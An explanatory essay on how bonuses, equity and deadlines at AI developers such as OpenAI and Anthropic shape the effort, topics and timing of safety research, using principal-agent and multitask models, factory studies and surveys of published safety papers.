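# How performance incentives affect safety research effort and timing inside AI developers

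## Pay, milestones and safety work inside AI developers

Performance incentives are rewards, such as bonuses, shares and promotions, that depend on what an employee achieves or how the employer fares. AI developers, the companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, offer these rewards on a scale with few precedents in business. They also employ people to do safety research, which is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Safety researchers receive shares as their colleagues do, and many work to product launch schedules. Their pay can therefore affect how much safety research they do, when they do it and what they report.

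Economists study such arrangements as a relation between a principal, here the company, which sets the pay, and an agent, here a researcher or a team, whose effort the principal cannot fully observe. Direct evidence from inside AI developers is scarce. The companies publish little about pay below the top ranks and almost nothing about how they judge safety staff, so much of what follows rests on theory and on studies of other industries.

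### Forms of pay and their size

Salary is a fixed sum that changes slowly. Equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, comes in two main forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets now, so it pays only if the share price rises. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of the share itself. Both usually vest, meaning the employee comes to own them in steps, commonly over four years, and forfeits whatever has not vested on leaving. The first vesting date is called the cliff. Nusca (2025) reported in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that OpenAI dropped its six-month cliff for new hires in December 2025.

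*Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary's accounts list £87.3 million in wages and salaries and £168 million in share awards, for an average of 110 staff. That is about £794,000 per person in salary and £1.5 million in shares. The subsidiary does commercial work as well as research, so these averages may not fit a safety team.

Across OpenAI, stock pay averaged roughly $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, takes the figure from a Wall Street Journal analysis of documents that OpenAI gave investors, which put stock pay at a projected 46% of 2025 revenue. The ratio was 15% at Google before its initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) and 6% at Facebook. OpenAI's revenue projection proved right. Audited 2025 revenue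 was $13.07 billion, according to Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and $1.5 million each for 4,000 people comes to $6 billion, or 46% of that. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* puts stock pay for the first quarter of 2026 above $2.3 billion. That was more than double the amount a year earlier, though it had fallen to about 40% of revenue.

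Companies also make one-off awards. In August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, chief executive Sam Altman told staff of a "special one-time award" for researchers and software engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* that about 1,000 people qualified, roughly a third of the workforce. The most sought-after researchers stood to receive mid-single-digit millions of dollars and engineers hundreds of thousands, paid quarterly over two years in stock, cash or both.

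Judging by its reported terms, the award was a retention payment, although its date makes it look like a prize for shipping GPT-5. Amounts depended on role and seniority, and no reported condition concerned the launch, an evaluation or a deadline. Altman gave "movement in the market" for technical staff as the reason, and Meta had by then hired away several of OpenAI's researchers. The award also covered safety staff, making it one of the few documented payments to safety researchers as a group. The public record of pay for an individual safety post is a job advertisement. OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus equity for a Head of Preparedness, a senior role focused on AI risk, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*.

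Anthropic's executive pay terms became public on October 26, 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its IPO. Financial Express, citing the filing, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei received $17.96 million for 2025, including $654,167 in salary, $9.26 million in RSUs and $4.03 million in options. Most of the rest was personal security and a share buyback. The options vested monthly through 2025. The RSUs vest quarterly from February 2026, but only if the IPO's registration statement takes effect. Daniela Amodei, the president, received the same equity. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received no equity in 2025. He holds 14 million options granted when he joined in 2024. A quarter of them vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years.

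Ordinary staff have similar terms. Most of their RSUs require four years of service and also carry a "performance condition", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. This is an accounting term, and here it again refers to the registration of the IPO, not to research results. Anthropic met the condition in November 2026 and sold shares at $83 each, the price given in Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. At that price, Dario Amodei's 2025 block of 1,717,000 RSUs is worth $142.5 million, about fifteen times its value in the pay table. Staff options alone had a paper value of $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Anthropic employed about 5,300 people by September, but it has not published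 a breakdown of the options' value by employee or team.

Staff cannot sell their shares whenever they want. They could sell 10% on the first day and another 35% after a results announcement. After that, most must commit to the number, price and date of a sale at least 30 days ahead, and many must do so 60 days ahead, Mint reports. An employee who learns of a serious flaw in a model therefore stays exposed to the share price while deciding what to do about it.

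Anthropic can also take pay back from executives, reportedly after a financial restatement (a correction of its published accounts). Harm caused by a model after release would not trigger this clawback. Anthropic separates pay from commercial success only for the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board and has a role in protecting the company's mission. According to Financial Express, each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash and may not hold Anthropic shares or have pay that depends on profits or the company's actions.

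The remaining rewards are informal. Managers rate their staff, and good ratings bring raises, more equity and promotion. Credit for a launch or authorship of a well-known paper helps a career inside and outside the company. No leading developer has published the criteria by which it rates safety researchers, so outsiders don't know how much a launch counts in those ratings.

### Kinds of safety research

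Safety research ranges from tests that take an afternoon to projects with no natural end. Alignment researchers study how to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend, and interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. A project in either field can take years and fail, and even a good result may not apply to the next generation of models. Other researchers build tools that colleagues can reuse, such as collections of tests, filters against misuse and software that monitors AI systems in use.

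Safety checks are the part of safety research that a team does on one model before the company releases it or uses it internally. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers measure whether the model could help someone do things like build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In red-teaming, people try to provoke the model into behaving badly. The company may use the results in a release gate, a rule that it may not train the model further, use it or release it until the model meets stated safety conditions. Releases usually have planned dates, so the checks do too, unlike most interpretability projects.

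Any scheme that pays for safety work has to deal with the difficulty of judging effort and care. A company can count the tests a team ran before a deadline, but it is much harder to tell whether the testers followed up a strange result, or whether a year of alignment work produced nothing because of bad luck or lack of effort. Even an evaluation that finds no problems could mean either that the model is safe or that the testers didn't search carefully.

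### Whether pay depends on releases or evaluations

There is no firm public evidence that a leading AI developer has paid staff for meeting a release date or for the result of a safety evaluation. Such a payment would be a milestone bonus, meaning pay or promotion that depends on reaching a stated event, often by a set date. These bonuses may well exist, since private companies have no duty to publish their bonus terms. But outsiders cannot identify one and observe its effect on safety work, so every claim about the effects of milestone bonuses at AI companies is an inference from theory or from other industries.

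The incentives that companies do disclose reward other things. Bloomberg's *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Meta gave senior executives stock options that unlock at share-price milestones. The exercise prices range from $1,116 to $3,727, while the share price was about $671 when Fortune (2026) reported on it the next month. An award to Elon Musk does include a technical milestone. It began at his AI company xAI, which merged with the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and covers 302.1 million shares in twelve blocks. The Edge Singapore reports that the blocks vest as SpaceX's market value rises from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, and only if the company has built data centres off the Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. This is a milestone award at an AI developer, but it goes to one owner for building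 data centres and is not tied to a model release.

Microsoft comes closest to paying for something like safety. Half of its executives' cash bonus depends on revenue and operating income, and the other half depends on an assessment of operational goals in security, products and customers, and culture, according to Fintool's *Judson Althoff*, a summary of one executive's pay. Security first counted in fiscal year 2025, as GeekWire noted. Security here mainly means defending Microsoft's software and customers against attackers, which only partly overlaps with AI safety. It also shares its half of the bonus with goals that a product launch could help to meet. At Meta, linking pay to safety is still only a proposal. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, backed a shareholder resolution on whether to tie executives' pay to progress in child safety.

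The largest gap in the record concerns researchers. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, citing Bloomberg, reports that stock for Meta's new AI hires is "typically tied to performance" and may take longer than four years to vest. Without the contracts, there is no way to tell whether "performance" means the share price, a manager's rating or the success of a model.

An explicit bonus is a written promise to pay a sum for a result, but staff can also respond to implicit rewards. They notice who gets promoted and which proposals win approval, form expectations, and plan accordingly. OpenAI provides a recent example. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's account, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo on December 3, 2026 that "time-discounted revenue" was now its north star. Under this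 measure, a dollar next month counts for more than a dollar in two years. Brockman asked staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it, and to plan around six months instead of two years, while keeping room for long-term bets such as drug development.

The reported passages of the memo do not mention bonuses or safety research. Even so, a researcher at OpenAI can infer from it which work will look good at the next review, and a three-year alignment study brings in no revenue within six months. It is not publicly known whether managers apply the memo to safety teams.

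### The principal-agent model

In a simple model, one researcher chooses whether to work hard on a safety problem or coast for a year. Hard work carries a personal burden, c, which includes the long hours and the more enjoyable or more visible projects given up. This burden is smaller for someone who cares about the problem. The company can't see how hard the researcher works, only whether the year ended in a success. Success is partly luck and has probability p if the researcher works hard and a lower probability q otherwise. The company pays a salary w regardless of the outcome and adds a bonus b after a success.

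With hard work the researcher expects w + pb − c. Coasting brings w + qb. Hard work is worthwhile when the first sum is at least as large as the second, which gives the condition for effort (economists call it the incentive constraint):

(p − q) × b ≥ c

A higher salary makes the job more attractive but gives the researcher no reason to work harder, since it is paid either way. Suppose hard work costs the researcher the equivalent of $20,000 and raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. A bonus for success must then be at least $20,000 / 0.2, or $100,000, to make the effort worthwhile. If success is poorly measured, so that hard work raises the chance only from 45% to 50%, the bonus must be at least $400,000. Where results are a weak sign of effort, as they are in much long-term safety research, bonuses become expensive and depend largely on luck.

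A separate condition governs whether the researcher takes the job and keeps it. The whole package has to match the outside option, u, which is what the person would get by leaving, including pay, freedom to publish and standing:

w + pb − c ≥ u

Salary does matter here. If an employee's outside option is worth $500,000 and the bonus is $100,000, as above, the company must pay a salary of at least $460,000.

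Limited liability means that an agent cannot lose more than the pay and wealth that the company can take away. In a poorly paid job, this limit makes bonuses more expensive for the company. If salary cannot go below zero, the $100,000 bonus leaves the researcher with an expected gain of $40,000 after the cost of effort, even if the outside option is worth nothing, and the company cannot recover that gain by lowering the salary. At AI developers, rival offers keep salaries far above zero, so limited liability hardly affects bonuses, but it does limit penalties. If a tester's careless safety check lets through a model that does a billion dollars of damage, the company can take only a small fraction of that sum from the tester under any contract.

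### Why promised future pay matters

The one-year model leaves out most of what AI developers actually offer, because their rewards arrive over several years. A dynamic model, one that follows the relationship through time, includes them. Let V stand for the value to the researcher of everything still to come from the company: salary, new grants, promotion, the choice of projects. V may be higher after a success than after a failure. Let d be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the researcher puts today on a dollar next year. The condition for effort becomes:

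(p − q) × [b + d × (V after success − V after failure)] ≥ c

A company can get hard work without paying a bonus. In the example with the $100,000 bonus, and with d at 0.9, the researcher only needs to expect that success will improve the rest of the job by about $111,000. A promotion can easily be worth that. Implicit rewards can therefore work like explicit ones, so launches may affect effort even at a company that publishes no milestone bonuses.

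Promises of future rewards motivate researchers only to the extent that they believe them. A researcher who sees an even chance of still being at the company next year, and who would carry nothing over to the next employer, will give future rewards half the weight, so the gap has to grow to about $222,000. A change of company priorities halfway through a project weakens the incentive in a similar way. In longer versions of the model, economists track the total value that the company has promised the agent from today onward. Good results raise this value, bad results lower it, and the agent's effort today depends on how much the results could change it. Limited liability matters again when the value reaches its minimum, because a company that has already taken away everything it promised has nothing left to threaten the agent with.

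Equity that vests with time does little to meet this condition for effort. Researchers who aren't fired receive it whether their project succeeds or fails, so it adds almost nothing to the difference in pay between the two outcomes. It mostly gives people a reason to stay. Its value does rise with the share price, but one person has little influence on the share price of a very large company. If a researcher holds $10 million of stock in a company worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's value at its IPO, and their project adds $1 billion to the company's value, the holding gains about $6,700, a third of the cost of effort in the example. The incentive is stronger for executives with far larger holdings and far more influence over the share price, but the work that raises the price need not be safety work.

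Effort in these formulas used to mean a researcher's hours, but it now covers more because AI agents do part of the research. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026 under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. When agents do the research, a safety researcher's effort consists of directing them, reviewing their output and securing computing time for them. The company decides how much computing time a safety team gets and can measure its use to the second, but it still cannot see how carefully a person reads the results. A team short of time before a launch can now run many more tests than it can review, so a record of the tests alone would make its review look more thorough than it was.

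## When release counts for more than safety in pay

So far the researcher has had one task. Real safety jobs combine several, and the company can observe some, such as releasing a model on time, far more easily than others, such as testing it carefully. Rewarding the more visible task can draw attention away from the less visible one, which economists call the multitask problem.

### The multitask model

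Early incentive theory struggled to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employer can measure their output. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained that rewarding employees for one task can draw their effort away from others. Teachers who earn more when test scores rise may drill the tested skills and spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing. A school that also values curiosity and clear writing may do better to pay a fixed salary.

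Their strictest result concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. Working on speed is as tiring as working on care, the builder is content to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee, and a job done without any care is worth nothing to the owner. With only a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to favor speed or care and will divide the hours as the owner asks. If the owner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on speed pays better than an hour spent on care. The builder then puts every hour into speed and the job is worthless, so the best bonus is zero.

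This would explain why clauses on timely completion are rare in home renovation but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. A bonus for launching a model on schedule resembles such a clause, so by the same reasoning it does the least damage where the company can check the quality of the safety work directly.

A milder version leaves room for both tasks. Let e1 be a researcher's release work and e2 their safety work. The personal burden of doing both is

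½(e1² + e2²) + γ·e1·e2

The number γ (gamma) describes how the tasks interact. When it is above zero, more of one task makes the other more burdensome, as when both compete for the same working week. The company pays a bonus at rate β (beta) for each unit of release work. It pays nothing extra for safety work because it cannot measure it, but the researcher has a motive of their own, s, which is what a unit of safety work is worth to them because they care about it. The researcher adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals the extra burden:

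β = e1 + γ·e2

s = e2 + γ·e1

Solving the two equations gives

e1 = (β − γs) / (1 − γ²)

e2 = (s − γβ) / (1 − γ²)

When γ is positive, a higher bonus for release work reduces safety work. The table shows the effort a researcher with s = 1 would choose, first where the tasks compete (γ = 0.5) and then where they help each other (γ = −0.5).

| Bonus rate β | Release work, γ = 0.5 | Safety work, γ = 0.5 | Release work, γ = −0.5 | Safety work, γ = −0.5 |
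|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

With competing tasks, safety work falls from 0.67 to 0.33 and then to zero as the bonus rises from 1 to 2, even though the researcher's concern for safety, s, stays the same. Hiring people who care about safety therefore helps, but a large enough bonus can still crowd out their safety work.

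The same model gives the company's best bonus. Suppose each unit of release work is worth B1 to the company and each unit of safety work B2. If the company can measure release work precisely, the best rate is

β = B1 − γ·B2

With γ = 0.5 and both kinds of work worth 2, the company should set the bonus at 1, half the bonus it would set if only release work mattered. Raising the bonus to 2 would lower the combined gain of company and researcher from 2.67 to 2. If safety work is worth 4 instead, the best bonus is zero, and this researcher does only safety work. Imprecise measurement lowers the best bonus further when the researcher dislikes risk, while competition for staff can push actual bonuses above the best level.

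But B2 is the value of safety work to the company, which may not bear all the harm its models cause. If the company ignores harm to outsiders, it will set the bonus higher than the public would want, even when it does the calculation correctly.

A company can also divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong bonuses, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weaker bonuses. An AI developer could pay release engineers for launches and keep alignment researchers on salary. Safety checks are harder to separate. Testers need access to the release team's model and often need that team to fix what they find, so if the engineers are paid a launch bonus, every request from the testers takes time from the work that earns it.

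Safety work and release work can compete for computing power even when researchers have time to spare. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research. The model assumes at the start that safety research gets 5% of the chips, capability research 50% and customers 45%. In a 2026 filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic does describe its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. As AI agents take on more of the research, a safety team's output depends more on its share of the chips. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch has a reason to argue for giving the safety team's chips to the release.

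### What bonuses did to quality in Chinese factories

The model predicts that a bonus for quantity lowers quality when nobody checks quality. This is difficult to test because researchers usually have to check quality to measure it, and workers who know about the check may behave differently. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, avoided this problem by using secret inspectors. They ran nine sessions between 2009 and 2012 at five firms in Fujian, China, where 126 workers assembled or packed clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The firms recorded how much each worker produced, but they sampled at most 5% of the goods for defects and did not trace faulty items to individual workers. The secret inspectors examined every item and knew which worker had produced it.

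Each session began with a few hours of normal work. Half the workers then got a letter offering a bonus for every item above an hourly target, while the others got one that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups swapped in the next round. The average target was 24% above normal output, and in one session the bonus added about 40% to a day's pay.

Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Nearly all of this came from workers on a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by 29% and defect rate by 97%. Among workers whose normal pay already depended on quantity, output rose by only 3.7% and defects did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that these workers were already producing close to their limit. In the journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) likewise find a statistically significant loss of quality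 only among workers on a flat wage.

The percentages make the loss of quality look larger than it was. Defects were rare, averaging 0.9% of possible mistakes in normal work, 1.2% with the encouraging letter and 1.6% with the bonus. In these simple averages, the difference between letter and bonus falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The 72.4% comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, which also adjusts for differences between workers. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added a tiny number to every rate. They report that its size does not affect their results. Even after subtracting faulty goods, the firms got more output with the bonus than without it. That result is good for a clock manufacturer, but it would not be good for an AI developer if the extra defect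 were a missed sign that a model can help build a weapon.

*The Hidden Costs of High-Performance Work Practices* reports similar evidence from a German steel plant, using monthly data on 25 production units from 1992 to 2001. Teamwork and performance pay led workers to produce more at lower quality, and to keep machines running instead of maintaining them. Maintenance resembles long-term safety research in that skipping it does little harm at first.

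Other studies found weaker effects or none, often where someone could see the quality of the work. One study that Hong and colleagues review, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), examined refereeing at an economics journal, which is closer to research than factory work is. Paying referees to deliver their reports before a deadline made them much faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not suffer. Their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know the referees' names, became slightly shorter.

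Like the flat-wage workers, most safety researchers earn about the same whatever they produce in a given month, because they are paid in salary and time-vested shares. A new launch bonus might therefore change their behaviour a lot. But the factory sessions lasted only about three days and involved simple tasks, and a safety researcher probably cares more about a model's flaws than a packer cares about a badly folded instruction sheet. The referee study suggests that a company could limit the damage by making sure someone competent reads the safety work and knows who did it.

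### Safety research that helps a release

When γ is negative, a bonus for release work also increases safety work. With γ = −0.5 in the table, raising the bonus from 1 to 2 increases safety work from 2 to 2.67. This happens only if doing one task makes the other easier for the person who does both. Higher company earnings from a safer model are not enough. Automatic tests that catch failures early may meet this condition, because they spare the release team repairs later.

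Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example of safety research that also improves the product. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards those they prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) asked how far this overlap, along with reputation and regulation, could explain companies' choice of research. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into eleven categories, and judged the companies' incentives to pursue each one. The table shows seven of the categories.

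| Kind of research | Papers | Company's incentive, as judged by Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes products more helpful, often quickly |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect: may help design better models and attract staff |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual inputs) | 10 | Opens up uses where failure is costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Help satisfy regulators and support claims of safety |
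| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | Little use for current products |
| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 1 | Little use, and could invite regulation or lawsuits |
| Safety among several interacting AI systems | 0 | Useful for AI agents, but blame for failures is unclear |

Work with a quick commercial use came first, which is consistent with the model. Incentives also seemed to matter within categories. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer ready-to-use forms of human feedback over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. They also noted that companies have reason both to develop safety evaluations and to make them easy to pass.

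Interpretability fits less well because it came second even though its benefits to the product were indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the papers on it, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this result better than commercial incentives do. In the model, that would correspond to a high s. The survey also leaves out unpublished work. This omission matters most for robustness, since a paper on defences can help attackers.

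A newer, broader count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk areas of actual use, such as medicine, persuasion and misinformation. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publish findings that could hurt sales or attract regulators. They also blame a focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

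Their own comparison with universities weakens the commercial explanation. University researchers do not sell the models, yet only 6% of their papers covered the same areas. Safety and reliability also made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI, against 12% at the universities. Commercial motives may still explain which safety topics companies choose, but these numbers are not evidence that companies publish less safety research overall.

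*Whose Safety? (2026)* extends the count to the end of 2025 for the whole field, without separating companies from universities. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 56% to 33%, and agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Delaney and colleagues had counted agent foundations as part of safety by design, which they expected companies to keep neglecting. The shift followed the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers new products to protect and new models to study, so commercial demand is only one possible cause. None of these counts includes data on pay, so they cannot show whether anyone changed topic because of a bonus.

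### Equity or cash for risk evaluators

Equity rewards everything that raises the value of the company, safety work included. The model can therefore show when shares help. Suppose investors value a unit of release work at v1 and a unit of safety work at v2. A researcher who owns a small fraction k of the company gains k·v1 from the first and k·v2 from the second. Adding these amounts to β and s in the formula for e2 shows that shares increase safety work if

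v2 > γ·v1

If γ is 0.5, investors would have to value safety work more than half as much as release work. They may well not, because a launch is public the same day, while they may never hear about a careful test that finds nothing.

The earlier example showed that these amounts are small for everyday effort. But one person who raises an alarm can delay a whole release. If the delay cut the share price by 5%, an evaluator with $10 million of stock would lose $500,000 on paper.

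Risk evaluators judge whether a model is safe enough to build or release. Paying them in cash is the simplest way to reduce this conflict of interest, because their pay would no longer fall when they recommended stopping.

Equity gives shareholders who plan to stay invested a reason to prevent an AI disaster, because one could ruin the developer. But a shareholder can lose no more than the shares are worth, however much harm a model does to others. The incentive also weakens once staff can sell. Anthropic's employees could sell part of their holdings soon after the IPO, long before some of the harms from a new model would become visible. An evaluator who earns only cash also has a stake in the company's future, because their future salary depends on it.

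Equity might also make an evaluator's warning more believable. If evaluators lose money by raising an alarm, colleagues can infer that they mean it, and may listen more readily to someone who shares their stake. A company with sound rules would act on the evidence regardless of the evaluator's losses, though real companies may not. But the prospect of losing money also discourages evaluators from giving warnings. An evaluator with doubtful evidence and a large holding has good reason to wait for more evidence, even when what they have already justifies delaying the release.

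The last reply is that young companies pay in shares because they lack cash. This argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to a whole workforce. Replacing all of OpenAI's stock pay with cash would take almost half of its 2025 revenue of $13 billion, and the company spent $34 billion that year.

Replacing shares with cash for evaluators alone would cost little. OpenAI does not publish how many evaluators it employs, but giving 100 of them the company's average stock pay in cash would cost $150 million, about 1.1% of its 2025 revenue. That is less than 0.2% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its IPO. A shortage of cash no longer explains why either company pays its evaluators in shares.

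Deciding whom to include is difficult in practice. Evaluators who have worked at a developer for years already own shares, and they would still own them under a new contract. Evaluators paid in cash could also buy stock, so the company would have to forbid it, as Anthropic already does for the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A wider rule would cover the engineers who supply the evidence and the executives who can overrule an evaluator. If the share price fell 5% below the IPO price, Dario Amodei's 2025 award of restricted stock units (RSUs) alone would fall in value by about $7 million.

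## How a bonus with a deadline moves effort over time

The multitask model covers how a researcher divides effort between two kinds of work, but not when they do the work. Milestone bonuses usually have a deadline, which changes when people work even if safety research is their only task and the bonus rewards it directly.

### Why effort rises towards the deadline

Suppose a researcher is looking for a reliable way to detect deception in a model. The company pays a bonus B if the researcher succeeds before date T and nothing afterwards. At each moment the researcher chooses an effort level e. The hazard rate, which is the chance of success per unit of time given no success so far, is λe, where λ is higher for easier problems. Effort places a burden of ½ce² per unit of time on the researcher. Working twice as hard is therefore four times as burdensome, which gives the researcher a reason to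 spread the work out.

Let V be the value of still being in the running at time t: the bonus the researcher can expect, minus the cost of the effort still to come. Success brings B but ends a position worth V, so the gain from succeeding now is G = B − V. Working at level e brings in λeG per unit of time and costs ½ce². The difference is largest when

e = λG/c

As time passes without success, V falls, because fewer chances remain. It falls at the rate at which the researcher was expecting to profit from those chances, which is λ²G²/(2c) at the best level of effort. B is fixed, so G rises at the same rate:

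dG/dt = λ²G²/(2c)

At the deadline no chances remain, V is zero and G equals B. Working back from there gives 1/G = 1/B + λ²(T − t)/(2c), and so

e(t) = (λB/c) / (1 + λ²B(T − t)/(2c))

The denominator shrinks to 1 as t approaches T, so effort rises until the last moment. Adding up the hazard rate over the whole period gives the chance of failing by T:

(1 + λ²BT/(2c))⁻²

Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, derives a more general version for teams and calls the rise in effort a "last-minute rush". This rush appears even in the plan that is best for the team as a whole. A manager who punishes a slow start may therefore be punishing sensible planning rather than procrastination.

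### The size of the rush

Let λ = c = 1, with time measured in months and money in units of $50,000. The $100,000 bonus from the earlier example is then B = 2, and the researcher has three months to earn it, so T = 3.

| Bonus and deadline | Effort at start | After 1 month | After 2 months | At deadline | Chance of success by deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000, 3 months | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 94% |
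| $200,000, 3 months | 0.57 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 98% |
| $100,000, 6 months | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 98% |

Doubling the bonus raises effort only slightly on the first day because it also makes later chances more valuable. With a $100,000 bonus, the researcher's position at the start is worth $75,000, so immediate success would gain them only $25,000. With a $200,000 bonus, the position is worth about $171,000, so immediate success would gain them about $29,000. On the last day there are no later chances, so success gains the researcher the whole bonus, and doubling the bonus doubles effort.

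Doubling the time to six months weakens the incentive on the first day but doesn't change it on the last. The researcher's starting position is now worth about $86,000, so immediate success gains only $14,000. Doubling either the time or the bonus raises the chance of success to 98%, because the formula depends on the product of B and T. The longer deadline costs the company half as much in expected bonuses as the doubled bonus, but the work arrives later. The researcher has a 67% chance of finishing within the first three months, compared with 98% under the doubled bonus.

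AI agents could also make effort rise more steeply before the deadline. The formulas depend on B and c only through the ratio B/c, so if agents halve the burden of each unit of effort, the researcher follows the same effort path as if the bonus had doubled. Most of the extra effort would come just before the deadline.

On hard problems, effort rises much less as the deadline approaches. If λ is 0.1 instead of 1 and the researcher has two years, a $100,000 bonus produces effort of 0.16 at the start and 0.20 at the end, with a 35% chance of success. Cutting the deadline to six months lowers that chance to 11%, and the company would have to quadruple the bonus to bring it back to 35%. A cut of this size would do the most damage to long-term safety research. OpenAI's new planning horizon is also six months, though it is not a bonus deadline.

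### What the company pays for

So far the researcher earns the bonus only by finishing the safety work. If the company instead pays B for releasing the model on time, whether or not the work is done, success adds nothing to the researcher's pay. G is then zero, and a researcher who cares only about pay makes no effort, however large the bonus. If the researcher cares enough about safety that finishing by the release date is worth $10,000 to them, effort rises from 0.15 to 0.20 over the three months and the chance of success is 41%, compared with 94% under the original contract.

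A company can also make the release wait for the work, which is a simple release gate, and pay the $100,000 whenever the researcher finishes. Suppose that delay costs the researcher 25% a month, meaning that anything a month away counts for about a quarter less. Without a deadline, the remaining problem looks the same every morning, so the researcher works equally hard each day. With a delay cost of r per unit of time, effort is

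e = √((r/λ)² + 2rB/c) − r/λ

which comes to about 0.78 here. The researcher has a 54% chance of finishing within one month, against 44% with the three-month deadline. By the end of the third month the deadline contract is slightly ahead, at 94% against 90%, but under the gate the researcher keeps working on the remaining cases, while under the deadline they stop.

This incentive works only if the researcher loses something from delay. If the loss is 5% a month, effort falls to 0.40, and if there is no loss, the researcher has no reason to start. A held-up release is expensive for an AI developer, but a safety researcher on a fixed salary may barely be affected. The incentive also requires that managers not override the gate when they want to release, which this calculation assumes.

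The company can also remove the rush by keeping the deadline and lowering the bonus as time passes. If the bonus starts at about $110,000 and falls steadily to $46,000 at three months, the researcher works at a constant effort level of 0.92. The chance of success by the deadline stays at 94%, but the chance of finishing in the first month rises from 44% to 60%. The expected payment falls from about $94,000 to $86,000 because the company no longer has to compensate the researcher for an exhausting final week.

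In *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, Green and Taylor (2016) also find that a falling reward is the best contract for a one-stage project, but for a different reason. Their agent can divert the project's money to private ends, such as a scientist's unauthorised pet project. To prevent this, the company has to promise a reward that covers what the agent could still gain by diverting money until the deadline. A later deadline improves the chance of success but requires a larger reward, so the company eventually stops the project even though it knows the problem is solvable. It sets an earlier deadline when diverting money is more tempting.

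Green and Taylor note that the company can do without this deadline if the agent has nothing to divert, effort is merely tiring, and success is impossible without effort. Whether a safety team needs a deadline therefore depends partly on what else its members could do with their time and computing power.

### Problems that may have no solution

Much alignment research also carries the risk that the approach may never work, and each failure makes the researcher more pessimistic. Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of being solvable and, if it is, each quarter of hard work has a 30% chance of solving it. The chance that the problem is solvable falls to 41% after one failed quarter, 33% after two, and 26% after three. If a solution is worth $1 million to the company and each quarter of work costs $90,000, the researcher should stop after the third failure, because a fourth quarter would bring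 in only about $77,000 on average.

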